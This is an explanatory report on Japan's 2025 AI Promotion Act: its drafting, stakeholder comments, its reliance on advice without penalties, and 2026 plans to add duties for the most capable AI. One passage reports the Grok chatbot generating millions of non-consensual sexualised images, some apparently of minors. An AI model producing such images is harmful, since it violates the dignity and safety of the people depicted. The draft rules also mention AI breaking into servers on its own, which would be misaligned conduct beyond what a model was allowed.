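# Reactions in Japan and abroad to Japan's AI Promotion Act and the study group behind it

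## What did the study group propose, and what does the Act do?

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025. Its official title is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology. The Act commits the government to supporting AI research and use, and creates a headquarters under the prime minister to direct that work. It also obliges companies to cooperate with government measures, but contains no fines or bans.

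The Act's design came from an expert panel, the AI Institutional Study Group, which the government set up in July 2024 to consider, among other things, whether Japan needed AI legislation. Until then ministries had dealt with AI through existing statutes and soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that the state expects companies to follow but does not enforce with legal penalties. The European Union had just taken the opposite approach with its AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI and attaches duties to others. Business federations, creators, lawyers and foreign analysts have argued about Japan's approach ever since. The government has now begun to move away from it, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), which the news site Nippon.com published on 27 November.

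### Who sat on the study group

The AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the final version of the interim report, lists the study group's fourteen members by name and employer. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the study group and its parent body, the AI Strategic Council. His deputy was Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body that works on methods for evaluating AI. The group also included four more academics and two commercial lawyers. Five members came from industry: one each from Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT, Keidanren (the country's main business federation), a software trade association and the Japan Deep Learning Association. Yuka Kakinuma, from a national association of consumer advisers, was the only consumer representative. No organisation of writers, artists or performers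 had a seat, and the group left copyright to other parts of government.

The hearings also leaned towards industry. Over three meetings in August and September 2024, the group heard fifteen outside witnesses, nine of them companies. Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm and Meta appeared on 12 September, and the other companies included the delivery firm Yamato, a large bank and two Japanese AI developers. The city of Kobe, which had passed its own AI ordinance, also gave evidence, but no consumer or creators' organisation did.

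### Law as the exception

The study group weighed rules with penalties against guidelines. Penalties make rules easier to enforce because public bodies can compel compliance, but they can also hold back the field they regulate, and legislators need time to define exactly what they forbid. Guidelines can change as fast as the technology does and hinder innovation less, but they depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The group saw a statute without penalties as a middle option, and the Act took that form. The group thought that writing a duty into law would by itself exert some discipline on companies in Japan and abroad.

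The group also made an argument specific to Japan. It wrote that Japanese companies have a reputation for taking legal compliance seriously and might respond to new regulation by holding back research and products more than the rules required. It presented this as common knowledge, without data. However, the same report observed that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) that people in Japan use. Japanese companies' compliance habits are little guide to how foreign ones would behave. The group argued that any rules should cover foreign and domestic companies alike, because exempting the foreign ones would put Japanese competitors at a disadvantage.

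The group's central recommendation was to respect companies' own initiative and limit legal regulation to matters where voluntary effort cannot be expected to work. It said ministries should turn first to existing laws. To show what those laws covered, it drew up a table matching fourteen risks from AI to statutes. Deepfakes (images, video or voice recordings made or altered with AI to appear to show a real person) fall under the criminal law on defamation, obscenity and fraud, among others. A self-driving car that malfunctions falls under road vehicle and product liability law. Only one risk, humans losing control of an AI as capable as themselves, has the entry "none". Some of the matches are loose. For the case of a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and dies by suicide, for example, the table lists the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention.

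The group did want legislation to provide for a central coordinating body with statutory authority, a national strategy, and a legal basis for the government to ask companies for information and look into serious incidents. It also advised ministries to consider new rules if the existing framework could not handle new risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* places this approach within a wider Japanese philosophy of "agile governance", according to which rigid rules made in advance soon go out of date in a fast-changing field.

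### From first meeting to full effect

The study group first met on 2 August 2024, in a joint session with its parent council. It published its draft report on 26 December, took public comments until 23 January 2025 and adopted the final version on 4 February. The cabinet approved a bill on 28 February and sent it to the Diet, which passed it three months later. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025, and the remaining chapters, on the national plan and the headquarters, took effect on 1 September.

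In November 2024 Cabinet Office officials prepared a briefing, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024), for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. It already uses the Act's name, marked as provisional, and its table of contents lists the same parts in the same order as the finished Act: general provisions, basic measures, a strategy, a headquarters and supplementary provisions. The study group did not meet between 12 September and 26 December, so officials had an outline of the bill before the group formally discussed its draft report and before the public could comment on it. Details could still change, but the basic choice of a promotional framework law was well advanced.

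### The 28 articles

Shinnosuke Fukuoka, one of the two commercial lawyers on the study group, compared the bill to Japan's existing "basic laws" on education and disaster response in a client newsletter, *AI新法を読み解く* (2025). Basic laws set out principles and government responsibilities for a field and leave the detailed rules to other statutes, so in his view it is natural that the bill has no penalties. He argued that medical AI belongs under the law on medicines and medical devices, and AI in cars under the road vehicles law, because a specialised statute can balance the interests in its field more finely than a general one.

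Article 3 sets out the Act's principles in five paragraphs. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), describes AI as a technology basic to economic development and important to national security. Under the Act, policy should therefore keep research capacity in Japan and make the country's AI industry more competitive. One paragraph names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse, and calls for transparency and "other necessary measures" in response.

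Ten of the Act's 28 articles (19 to 28) deal with the AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations, and can ask anyone else to cooperate where it finds this "particularly necessary". Its main task is to draft the AI Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI under Article 18, which the cabinet then approves. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. Several other articles list what the state should do to promote AI: fund research through to practical use, open large computing facilities and datasets to researchers and companies, train specialists, educate the public and help write international norms.

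One of the two provisions that matter most to companies is Article 13, which requires the government to draw up guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms. The study group was thinking mainly of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed under Japan's chairmanship in 2023. It suggested that the guidelines might cover steps to reduce inappropriate outputs, disclosure of a system's risks and some transparency about training data. The headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. They exist alongside the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in 2024 and have since updated.

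Under Article 7, anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in business, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. This covers a bank with a chatbot as well as the company that built the underlying model. Universities and citizens need only "endeavor" to cooperate. Fukuoka nonetheless considered the Article 7 duty largely a statement of principle, since it requires only cooperation and carries no penalty. The law firm One Asia Lawyers, in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), says Article 7 is in substance the only one of the 28 articles addressed to companies. It warns clients against concluding that no action is needed, because the guidelines cover what the statute leaves open.

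The Act relies on administrative guidance to deal with individual companies. This is the Japanese practice in which ministries steer businesses through non-binding advice and requests. Article 16 allows the government to study cases of harm and advise those involved, and Fukuoka thought the government could also use it to publish the names of unscrupulous companies.

The Act's supplementary provisions require the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results where it finds this necessary. They set no date for the review, which Fukuoka contrasted with Japan's law on personal information, which comes up for review every three years. The government can therefore wait indefinitely or move early. Less than a year after the Act came fully into force, the second Basic Plan committed ministries to reviewing their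 systems, "including those under the AI Act".

### "The most AI-friendly country"

The slogan "the world's most AI-friendly country" is older than the study group. It comes from the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), which a project team of the governing party published on 11 April 2024 with the subtitle 世界一AIフレンドリーな国へ ("toward the world's most AI-friendly country"). The team defined such a country as the one that understands AI best and where AI is easiest to research, develop and deploy. It expected the policy to strengthen Japanese industry and attract talent and investment from abroad, while keeping the risks to citizens as small as possible.

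In that first version, friendliness included some binding law. The team wanted to rely mainly on voluntary compliance with guidelines and add a minimal legal framework for AI models that pose extremely large risks. Five lawyers and academics had already given the team a draft law, provisionally called the Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI. Two of them, the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, joined the study group a few months later. The Act that eventually passed contains the white paper's measures to promote AI but no binding safety duties for the riskiest models.

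The government also dropped the borrowed English word "friendly" from the Japanese wording. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, has 最もAIを開発・活用しやすい国へ, literally "toward the country where AI is easiest to develop and use". The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, translates this as "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The Japanese phrase is narrower because it concerns ease for developers and users.

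The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) used the slogan as the heading of its opening chapter and linked it to population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, problems the government hopes AI will help relieve. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the aim but acknowledges that the gaps between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. The Act was fully in force for only the last four months of that year, so the wider gaps are poor evidence against it.

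### The figures behind the bill

In its one-page summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the Cabinet Office said legislation was needed because Japan lags in developing and using AI and much of the public is uneasy about it. As evidence of the lag in use, it cited survey results from the communications ministry's 2024 White Paper on Information and Communications. For the unease, it cited a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries.

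| | Source | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | Communications ministry, 2024 | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | Communications ministry, 2024 | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | KPMG, 2023 | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | KPMG, 2023 | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

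The page also cites figures for private investment in AI in 2023 from Stanford University's AI Index Report 2024. Japan ranked twelfth with about $0.7 billion, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States.

The choice of countries makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Japan's 13% was the lowest figure in the KPMG study. Its 77% fell in the middle of the 17 countries, as the AI Institutional Study Group had noted, but it looks like the highest when compared with only the United States, Germany and China.

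The figures on use and investment support promoting AI, while those on trust support regulating it. The government connected these aims by treating unease as one cause of low use, so that rules which reassured people would also help the industry. That is plausible, and the country in the table with the least trust in its rules also has the fewest users, but two separate surveys of four countries cannot establish the link. The party's white paper had also listed other obstacles, such as organisations not knowing what AI could do for them or having nobody ready to introduce it.

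The KPMG answers also don't show what kind of regulation people wanted. Respondents who said that AI needs regulation might have been content with guidelines, or might have meant prohibitions and fines. Another survey in the interim report asked 4,000 people in Japan more specifically what they wanted from the government. 66% chose stronger legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI-related crime, more than chose any other option, including ethical guidelines.

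## What did business groups, creators and the public ask for?

The four-week consultation on the study group's draft report drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Companies generally supported the plan to rely on existing laws and guidelines, and focused on limiting what the government could demand from them. Creators' organisations wanted binding rules, especially on training data (the text, images and sound developers use to build AI models), and many individuals wanted penalties.

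These numbers show which parts of the draft respondents cared about. Individuals wrote most often about the choice between legislation and soft law, which drew 975 comments, while organisations wrote most often about transparency. The numbers do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and one person could submit several comments. Officials also published only a selection of the comments, some of them edited, and did not say how many people held each view.

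Six of the 38 organisations represented rights holders in animation, film, music and the press. Most of the others were companies and trade associations, and about a quarter of the 38 were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries.

### Guidelines first

Companies had already presented their views to the study group at its hearings in September 2024. The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of the hearing on 10 September, records what two Japanese AI developers said. ABEJA's lawyer argued that the risk of an AI system depends on its use, so the rules should too. He thought much of the information regulators ask developers to disclose was of little value, because the results of safety tests can't be compared without an agreed testing method. Preferred Networks said companies and their customers already avoid unethical AI to protect their reputations, and that legislation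 should be used only where this fails. Its representative knew of no concrete problem that existing law could not handle.

Two days later NTT proposed starting with guidelines, collecting cases of actual harm and then legislating against those. The banking group SMBC also wanted laws aimed at known cases of misuse. Microsoft's Japanese arm asked for more regulation than either, according to the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). The company proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government and operators of the computing infrastructure to hold a licence. The operators could then check that developers had given notice. Microsoft's representative said the idea followed a US executive order on AI. The United States revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Microsoft noted this a few days later in written comments published under its name, in which it praised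 soft law and did not repeat the proposal.

Google supported the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to research, develop and deploy AI. It also asked the government to keep any new guidelines general, since ministries had already issued detailed ones for business.

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business federation headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, the founder of the online retailer Rakuten, argued against penalties. JANE's *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2024), submitted in January 2025 and misdated by a year, warns that penalties could discourage innovation and research. JANE wanted the government to rely on "certain duties and responsibilities" instead. The duty to cooperate in Article 7 of the Act is close to this. JANE accepted that the government needed some means of investigating companies to deal with bad actors. It suggested that the government issue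 guidelines, find out how companies behaved and strengthen the system later if necessary.

JANE also complained that existing rules treated companies unequally. A general-purpose chatbot might recommend a particular insurance product and link to it, while a Japanese company launching a dedicated financial advice service had to be careful not to break licensing law. JANE wanted the government to decide whether such chatbots should follow the same rules as human advisers or a separate set.

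Amazon was more worried about disclosure. It wanted the government to request information only in connection with a specific risk, and no more than necessary. It urged caution about requiring companies to reveal training data or explain how their systems reach results. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a global trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, opposed disclosure duties that might expose trade secrets or weaken security. Both organisations also argued that standards for auditing AI were too immature for outside certification.

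NTT Data, an IT services company, favoured legally requiring developers to give information to the businesses that build services on their models, but opposed a similar duty on those businesses towards their own customers. SoftBank wanted machine-readable standards that website owners could use to tell AI developers not to use their content. Its position was closer to the creators' than to Amazon's. A start-up in the same consultation argued that a right to refuse training would lead to a market in which developers paid for data.

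### The same rules for foreign companies

Companies, creators and consumer advisers all wanted the rules to cover foreign businesses. SoftBank feared that some foreign companies would weigh the risk of penalties against the profits and decide to operate in legal grey areas, driving Japanese competitors out of the market. The electronics and IT industry association JEITA suggested applying AI rules abroad the way Japan applies its personal information law. Fujitsu also asked for equal treatment.

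JEITA thought Japanese companies' compliance habits were a poor starting point for policy because so much generative AI came from abroad. It also objected to any suggestion that foreign companies were less ethical, saying that many had higher standards than Japanese ones.

Equal treatment would only partly address SoftBank's concern, because a company willing to risk a fine has even less reason to hold back under a law without fines. In September, Preferred Networks had raised a separate problem, saying that even if Japan passed a law on the most advanced models, foreign developers were unlikely to hand over information that touched on their own countries' security.

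### Keidanren's part

Keidanren does not appear on the published list of respondents. Its representative on the study group was Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC, which submitted its own comments. The minutes do not name the members who spoke, but two statements are probably hers.

The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) contains the minutes of the 26 December meeting that approved the draft. A member argued for starting with existing laws and soft law, identifying the risks they could not cover in each industry, and only then debating binding rules. The member wanted the government to set overall goals and leave the details to industry. The member also praised the draft for taking business activity into account and asked officials to listen to the business community when they wrote the law.

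On 4 February 2025 a member supported the final report on behalf of the business community and spoke of "AI-powered" companies and society, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). "AI-powered" is a slogan of the business federation Keidanren, which used it in a December 2024 policy vision and again in a January 2026 presentation to a working group. The presentation, published by the Cabinet Office, also summarised Keidanren's 2023 AI strategy, which called for active use of AI, management of its risks and stronger development in Japan.

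Keidanren's view of the Act itself is harder to establish. The 2026 presentation was about promoting legal services that use generative AI. Keidanren's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) treats AI mainly as a field for investment and lists the federation's main papers from April 2025 to March 2026. One paper sets out a strategy for robots and AI, but no title mentions the Act. The list starts too late to include any statement from February or March 2025, when the bill went to the Diet.

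### What creators and consumers wanted

The newspaper publishers' association asked for stronger copyright protection and a requirement that AI companies disclose their training data. It pointed to EU copyright law, which lets rights holders refuse to have their work used for training under certain conditions. It also cited the US Justice Department's attempt to make Google let websites keep their content out of its search answers.

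Japan's record industry association proposed that developers and providers keep records of the works they had used, and that people with an interest in those works be able to obtain the information promptly through a set procedure. It also wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content and a duty to disclose who had made a deepfake so that victims could seek redress.

NAFCA, an association for the anime and film industries, objected to the goal of making Japan's system a model for the world. It said other countries were regulating AI to protect their citizens' rights, while Japan was offering its citizens' rights to the world. It found this hard to reconcile with a government policy that treats films, animation and other content as a core industry. NAFCA wanted the report to name the use of a person's voice in pornography or defamation as a typical risk. It argued for a new personal right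 to cover such cases, because the existing right of publicity protects celebrities but not ordinary people. It did not oppose all AI, and hoped certification would help developers who used properly sourced data prove that they had done so.

Individuals made many of the same demands, but more of them asked for punishment. Some wanted criminal penalties for training on works without permission. Others cited deepfake pornography, threats against artists by users of generative AI, and automated programs that disrupted websites while collecting data. They did not believe voluntary efforts could stop people acting in bad faith. One person wanted Japan to drop its aim of being the easiest country in which to develop AI and aim instead to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI. Another suggested starting with strict labelling rules and relaxing them as the technology developed.

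These examples cast some doubt on Preferred Networks' view that existing law was sufficient. However, harm can also persist when a law exists but nobody enforces it, and few people distinguished between missing laws and weak enforcement in the published comments. One commenter did, pointing out that people in Japan seldom sue and that many victims would give up because of the cost. Not every individual wanted tighter rules. One asked for flexible guidelines, and another wanted help for businesses that opponents of AI had abused online.

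The consumer advisers' association asked the government to study the risks consumers actually faced, act quickly on false information and teach people how AI works. At the December meeting a member, probably the association's representative Yuka Kakinuma, described investment scams that used deepfakes, fake online shops and AI-driven phishing, and called for strict legal regulation of fraud against consumers.

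### What changed in the report

The study group and its parent council met for half an hour on 4 February, twelve days after the consultation closed. Officials told them that the revisions did not change the substance of the report, and the members approved it without objection. The table compares some of the main requests with the outcomes that Japan's Cabinet Office recorded.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
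|---|---|---|
| Laws with penalties | Individuals | Not adopted; officials added examples of crimes that existing law covers and an outline of what guidelines might contain |
| Duty to disclose training data | Newspaper publishers, individuals | Not adopted; the outline mentions "appropriate transparency" of training data |
| Compulsory labels or watermarks | Record industry, NAFCA, individuals | Not adopted; the report notes that such duties exist |
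| Treating suppliers of training data as main actors | NAFCA, individuals | Noted; officials said the text already mentioned other parties |
| Hearing from rights holders | Individuals | Noted |
| Narrow limits on government requests for information | Amazon, BSA, Google and others | Noted |
| More on AI's benefits for science and creativity | JEITA | Added |
| More on teaching people about AI | Consumer advisers, JEITA, individuals | Added |

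Individuals did get a few details of the report changed. One proposed adding the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention to the table of risks and statutes, and officials added it. Calls for penalties also led officials to add a passage on what the guidelines might cover, including inappropriate outputs and training data. But the officials' replies sometimes overstated a concession. They told people who demanded compulsory labels that they had revised the report, but the revision only mentioned labelling duties as an example.

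Officials merely noted most requests from companies too, but this mattered less to the companies because the draft already followed the approach most of them preferred.

### Complaints about implementation

Once the Act was in force, business groups turned to how the government was carrying it out. In comments on the first AI Basic Plan, JANE (2025) asked for an explicit promise to review the laws that reserve certain work for lawyers, doctors and other professionals. It feared these laws were discouraging Japanese companies from offering AI services. As an example, it cited the Justice Ministry's position on a service that did little more than summarise articles about employment questions.

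The consultation on the second plan drew complaints that it was too short. The government issued the draft on Friday 19 June 2026 and set Tuesday 23 June as the deadline. BSA (2026) said this left no time to consult its members and asked for at least 30 days in future. It sent its recommendations on 10 July, four days before the cabinet adopted the plan. JANE met the deadline, but its *Submitted Comments on the "AI Basic Plan (Draft)"* (2026) asked for about a month next time. The study group's draft had been open for comment for four weeks. Short consultations are a particular problem under the Act because much of what the government expects of companies appears in plans and guidelines that the Diet does not vote on.

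JANE still wanted self-regulation under guidelines, but now asked that companies face less legal liability in return for following them. It also wanted ministries to interpret the rules consistently. In its full comments, JANE (2026) warned that proposed fines under the personal information law could discourage business if the government did not make clear which cases they covered.

BSA objected to parts of the plan that aimed to reduce dependence on particular countries or companies. It argued that Japan's control over AI depended on its ability to manage risks, not on where a product came from. Several Japanese companies had asked for the opposite in 2024. NTT had called for a "Japan first" AI policy, and Preferred Networks had suggested that government purchasing rules could favour Japanese models in some areas.

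Meanwhile, the creators' demands had become part of a separate draft code on generative AI, transparency and intellectual property. Under its "comply or explain" method, companies either follow each principle or explain why they don't. Although JANE had supported soft law as the alternative to penalties, in January 2026 it asked Japan's Cabinet Office which article of the Act this soft-law code was based on. It also asked that companies be able to use their existing corporate reports for any disclosure.

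The government continued with the idea in its June 2026 intellectual property plan, which provided for work on a transparency code, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights, as Sekiguchi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*. The draft Basic Plan also promised to promote payments to content holders. BSA replied that the plan did not make clear who should pay whom, or for what, and said that training on publicly available data does not infringe copyright in Japan. It cited Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which allows the use of works for data analysis except where this would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner".

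## Can the Act prevent harm without penalties?

The government's main tool against a company whose AI has harmed people is Article 16 of the Act, which lets it investigate and give advice. A company that ignores the advice faces no penalty under the Act. In November 2026 a government working group reported that some companies had not cooperated with Article 16 inquiries, and it proposed binding duties for providers of the most capable AI. Those duties would cover cyberattacks and weapons, but not sexual deepfakes, which Diet members had singled out when they debated the bill.

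### How Article 16 works

Under Article 16, the state gathers information on AI research and use. It also analyses cases where developing or using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way has infringed people's rights or interests. Depending on the results, it gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, and takes "other necessary measures".

If an image generator produces sexual pictures of a real person, officials can ask the company how its filters work and what it has done about the pictures. Article 7 obliges the company to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to reply. Officials can then advise the company to tighten the filters, but it can decline that too, and only another law could force it to reply or act.

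The article does not mention publishing a company's name, and the official overview of the Act from Japan's Cabinet Office lists only guidance, advice and information. Commentators, including Fukuoka, the lawyer on the study group, still expected the government to name companies. Dogan Kosterit (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, wrote that many sources thought the government was likely to "name and shame", and that companies might be restrained by worry about their reputations. Caitlin Andrews, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, went further and described disclosing malicious actors as a power the government already had. If the government does have this power, it must come from the general words "information" or "other necessary measures".

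Article 16 also gives officials few standards for judging a company's conduct. The government's guidelines under the Act apply to overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan, but they neither define "appropriateness" nor set mandatory standards, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) pointed out. A company that disagrees with official advice can therefore argue that its conduct was appropriate.

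### Is advice enough?

The study group had proposed a legal basis for requesting information from companies, but Diet members doubted that this would always be enough. On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, the upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted a supplementary resolution, a non-binding list of requests to the government. The committee asked the government to study effective ways to deal with foreign companies and companies that ignore guidance, and to act on the results. It also asked the government to consider regulation graded by risk if existing laws and guidelines could not handle new dangers. But it asked officials not to burden companies with excessive demands for information, a request Amazon and other companies had made in the consultation.

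A year later, on 29 June 2026, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Council, which advises the prime minister, published *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*. They called for stricter enforcement, partly so that companies would compete on equal terms. They also argued that modernising regulation for AI should include adding or strengthening rules where the risk justified it, not just loosening them.

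The main defence of the Act is that Japanese companies usually heed officials without being fined. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum told the IAPP that administrative penalties are often a last resort in Japan, and gave the enforcement of the personal information law as an example. Policymakers might therefore think that guidance would keep companies broadly in line and risks manageable. Seth Hays, managing director of the consultancy APAC GATES, said the Act intentionally lacks an enforcement mechanism. It was meant to encourage responsible behaviour without deterring investment, and the government could add enforcement later.

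Lee's example is now weaker. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that the Diet amended the personal information law on 10 July 2026 to introduce administrative fines. The fines apply only in narrow circumstances. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* lists conditions that include the company being paid for the violation, significant harm, more than 1,000 people being affected and the company failing to take reasonable care. The fine corresponds to what the company received. Penalties remain a last resort under that law, but the Diet evidently thought the regulator needed them.

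The Act's defenders also argue that it does not need penalties because other laws have them. Whether that is true depends on the harm. For instance, the new fines could apply to an AI company that was paid for misusing many people's personal data, but sexual deepfakes are harder to deal with.

### What existing law does about sexual deepfakes

When the Diet passed the Act, prosecutors could use three main laws against sexual deepfakes.

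| Law | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Penal Code, obscenity | Distributing or publicly displaying obscene images, including artificial ones | Images made for private use; sexualised images that are not legally obscene, such as a real person edited into a bikini |
| Penal Code, defamation | Publishing a fake that damages a real person's reputation | Prosecutors need a complaint from the victim; the case is harder if viewers know the image is fake |
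| Child pornography law | Making, sharing or possessing sexual images of a real person under 18 | Invented children; doubtful for a child's face on an adult's body |

An adult victim thus depends mostly on obscenity and defamation laws, neither of which makes it a crime simply to create a sexual image of someone without consent. Japan's 2014 law on revenge pornography is a poor fit because it protects people who have actually been photographed or filmed. Children have stronger protection because possessing an image can be an offence, but prosecutors still have to connect the image to a real child.

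These laws are also aimed mainly at the person who makes or posts the image. They place no general duty on the developer of an image generator to stop it from producing such images. A separate law requires large online platforms to handle removal requests promptly, but by then the image is already online.

The Cabinet Committees of both houses addressed deepfake pornography in their resolutions on the AI bill. On 24 April 2025, the lower house committee asked for strict enforcement of existing laws against it, especially where it used images of children. The committee also asked for protection for victims, more pressure on website operators to delete illegal material, and a study of how to make these measures more effective. The upper house committee repeated these requests and also asked the government to make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints. It also called for a study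 of possible legislation on publicity rights and intellectual property. Neither committee asked for a specific duty on AI developers to block sexual deepfakes.

### Grok in January 2026

Seven months after the Act passed, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the site's chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. These figures are best read as rough estimates because the entry is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

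A direct sample also showed that the problem was widespread. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X around the new year, collected without selecting for content. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18.

Japan's response followed the same steps as Article 16, though it is unclear whether officials formally used the article. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no reply, according to a Reuters report carried by The Vibes, *Japan launches probe into X’s AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) reported the same day that the government had threatened "all possible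 measures" against the company.

X had already announced restrictions by then, after criticism from many countries. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes a company post of 14 January about technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, which applied to all users on X. The change is hard to credit to Japan's request, since California's attorney general and others were also pressing the company.

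X also tied part of its promise to local law, saying Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal", according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). The protection people get from such a promise depends on what their own country prohibits. A bikini picture of an adult is unlikely to count as obscene in Japan, so the gaps in Japanese law matter even when a company says it will obey the law everywhere.

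### The government's own finding

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government set up a working group in October 2026 to review the Act and related laws. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group. At least three members, Naoto Ikegai, Keiji Tonomura and Miho Naganuma, had sat on the study group. Ikegai, Tonomura and another member, the lawyer Atsushi Okada, had also worked on a draft of a binding law for the governing party in 2024, before the Act existed.

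*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), from the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, summarises the minutes of the first meeting, on 28 October, which do not name the speakers. One member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 presupposes that an infringement has already happened, and asked whether the state should be able to demand reports when there was only a risk of one. A member also noted that laws for particular industries mostly regulate how companies use AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

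Some members did not want an AI law to cover problems that the personal information law or industry rules could handle, and they warned that companies unsure whether the law applied to them would hold back. There was also concern that if Japan could not enforce the law abroad, domestic companies would carry most of the burden.

The working group wrote in a draft outline of its conclusions, circulated on 18 November, that some companies had not cooperated with state inquiries under Article 16. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which reported the finding in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), noted that the outline named neither the companies nor the inquiries. It is therefore unclear whether X was one of the companies. The finding shows that the legal duty to cooperate was not enough in every case, but the outline did not give the number of companies that had cooperated, so it is also unclear how often the voluntary approach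 fails.

### What the draft amendment would add

The working group wanted to keep the Act's approach for most risks. It wrote that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan should continue to rely on existing laws and guidelines. It proposed binding rules only for dangers that have become more prominent since the Act passed: people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI behaving unexpectedly in ways that cause serious disruption.

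The rules would apply to providers, including foreign ones, whose AI services are capable enough to play a central part in such harm and reach a certain level of use in Japan. Services with a narrow purpose and little risk might be exempt. The group was wary of imposing the same duties on a company that only builds another provider's AI into its own product, since the original provider is better placed to make the AI safe.

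The outline set no threshold for capability. EU and Californian rules use the amount of computation as a measure, but one member thought that the computation needed would fall over time and that regulators would also have to test what models can do. The outline gave Japan's AI Safety Institute a larger role but did not settle how large.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. The duties it would impose are apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home that relays a Kyodo news agency report, states that providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about, for example, methods of cyberattack or the production of biological weapons, prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own, and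 report serious incidents. People and companies that only use AI would not face penalties.

The government would first recommend that a provider with weak safeguards improve them, then order it to do so, and seek a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. The working group called this an "indirect" penalty and proposed a similar one for failing to report. Officials would still begin with advice, as is usual in Japan, but companies would know that an order could follow. This sequence could be slow in an emergency. In October, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate punishment, but the November outline kept to indirect penalties.

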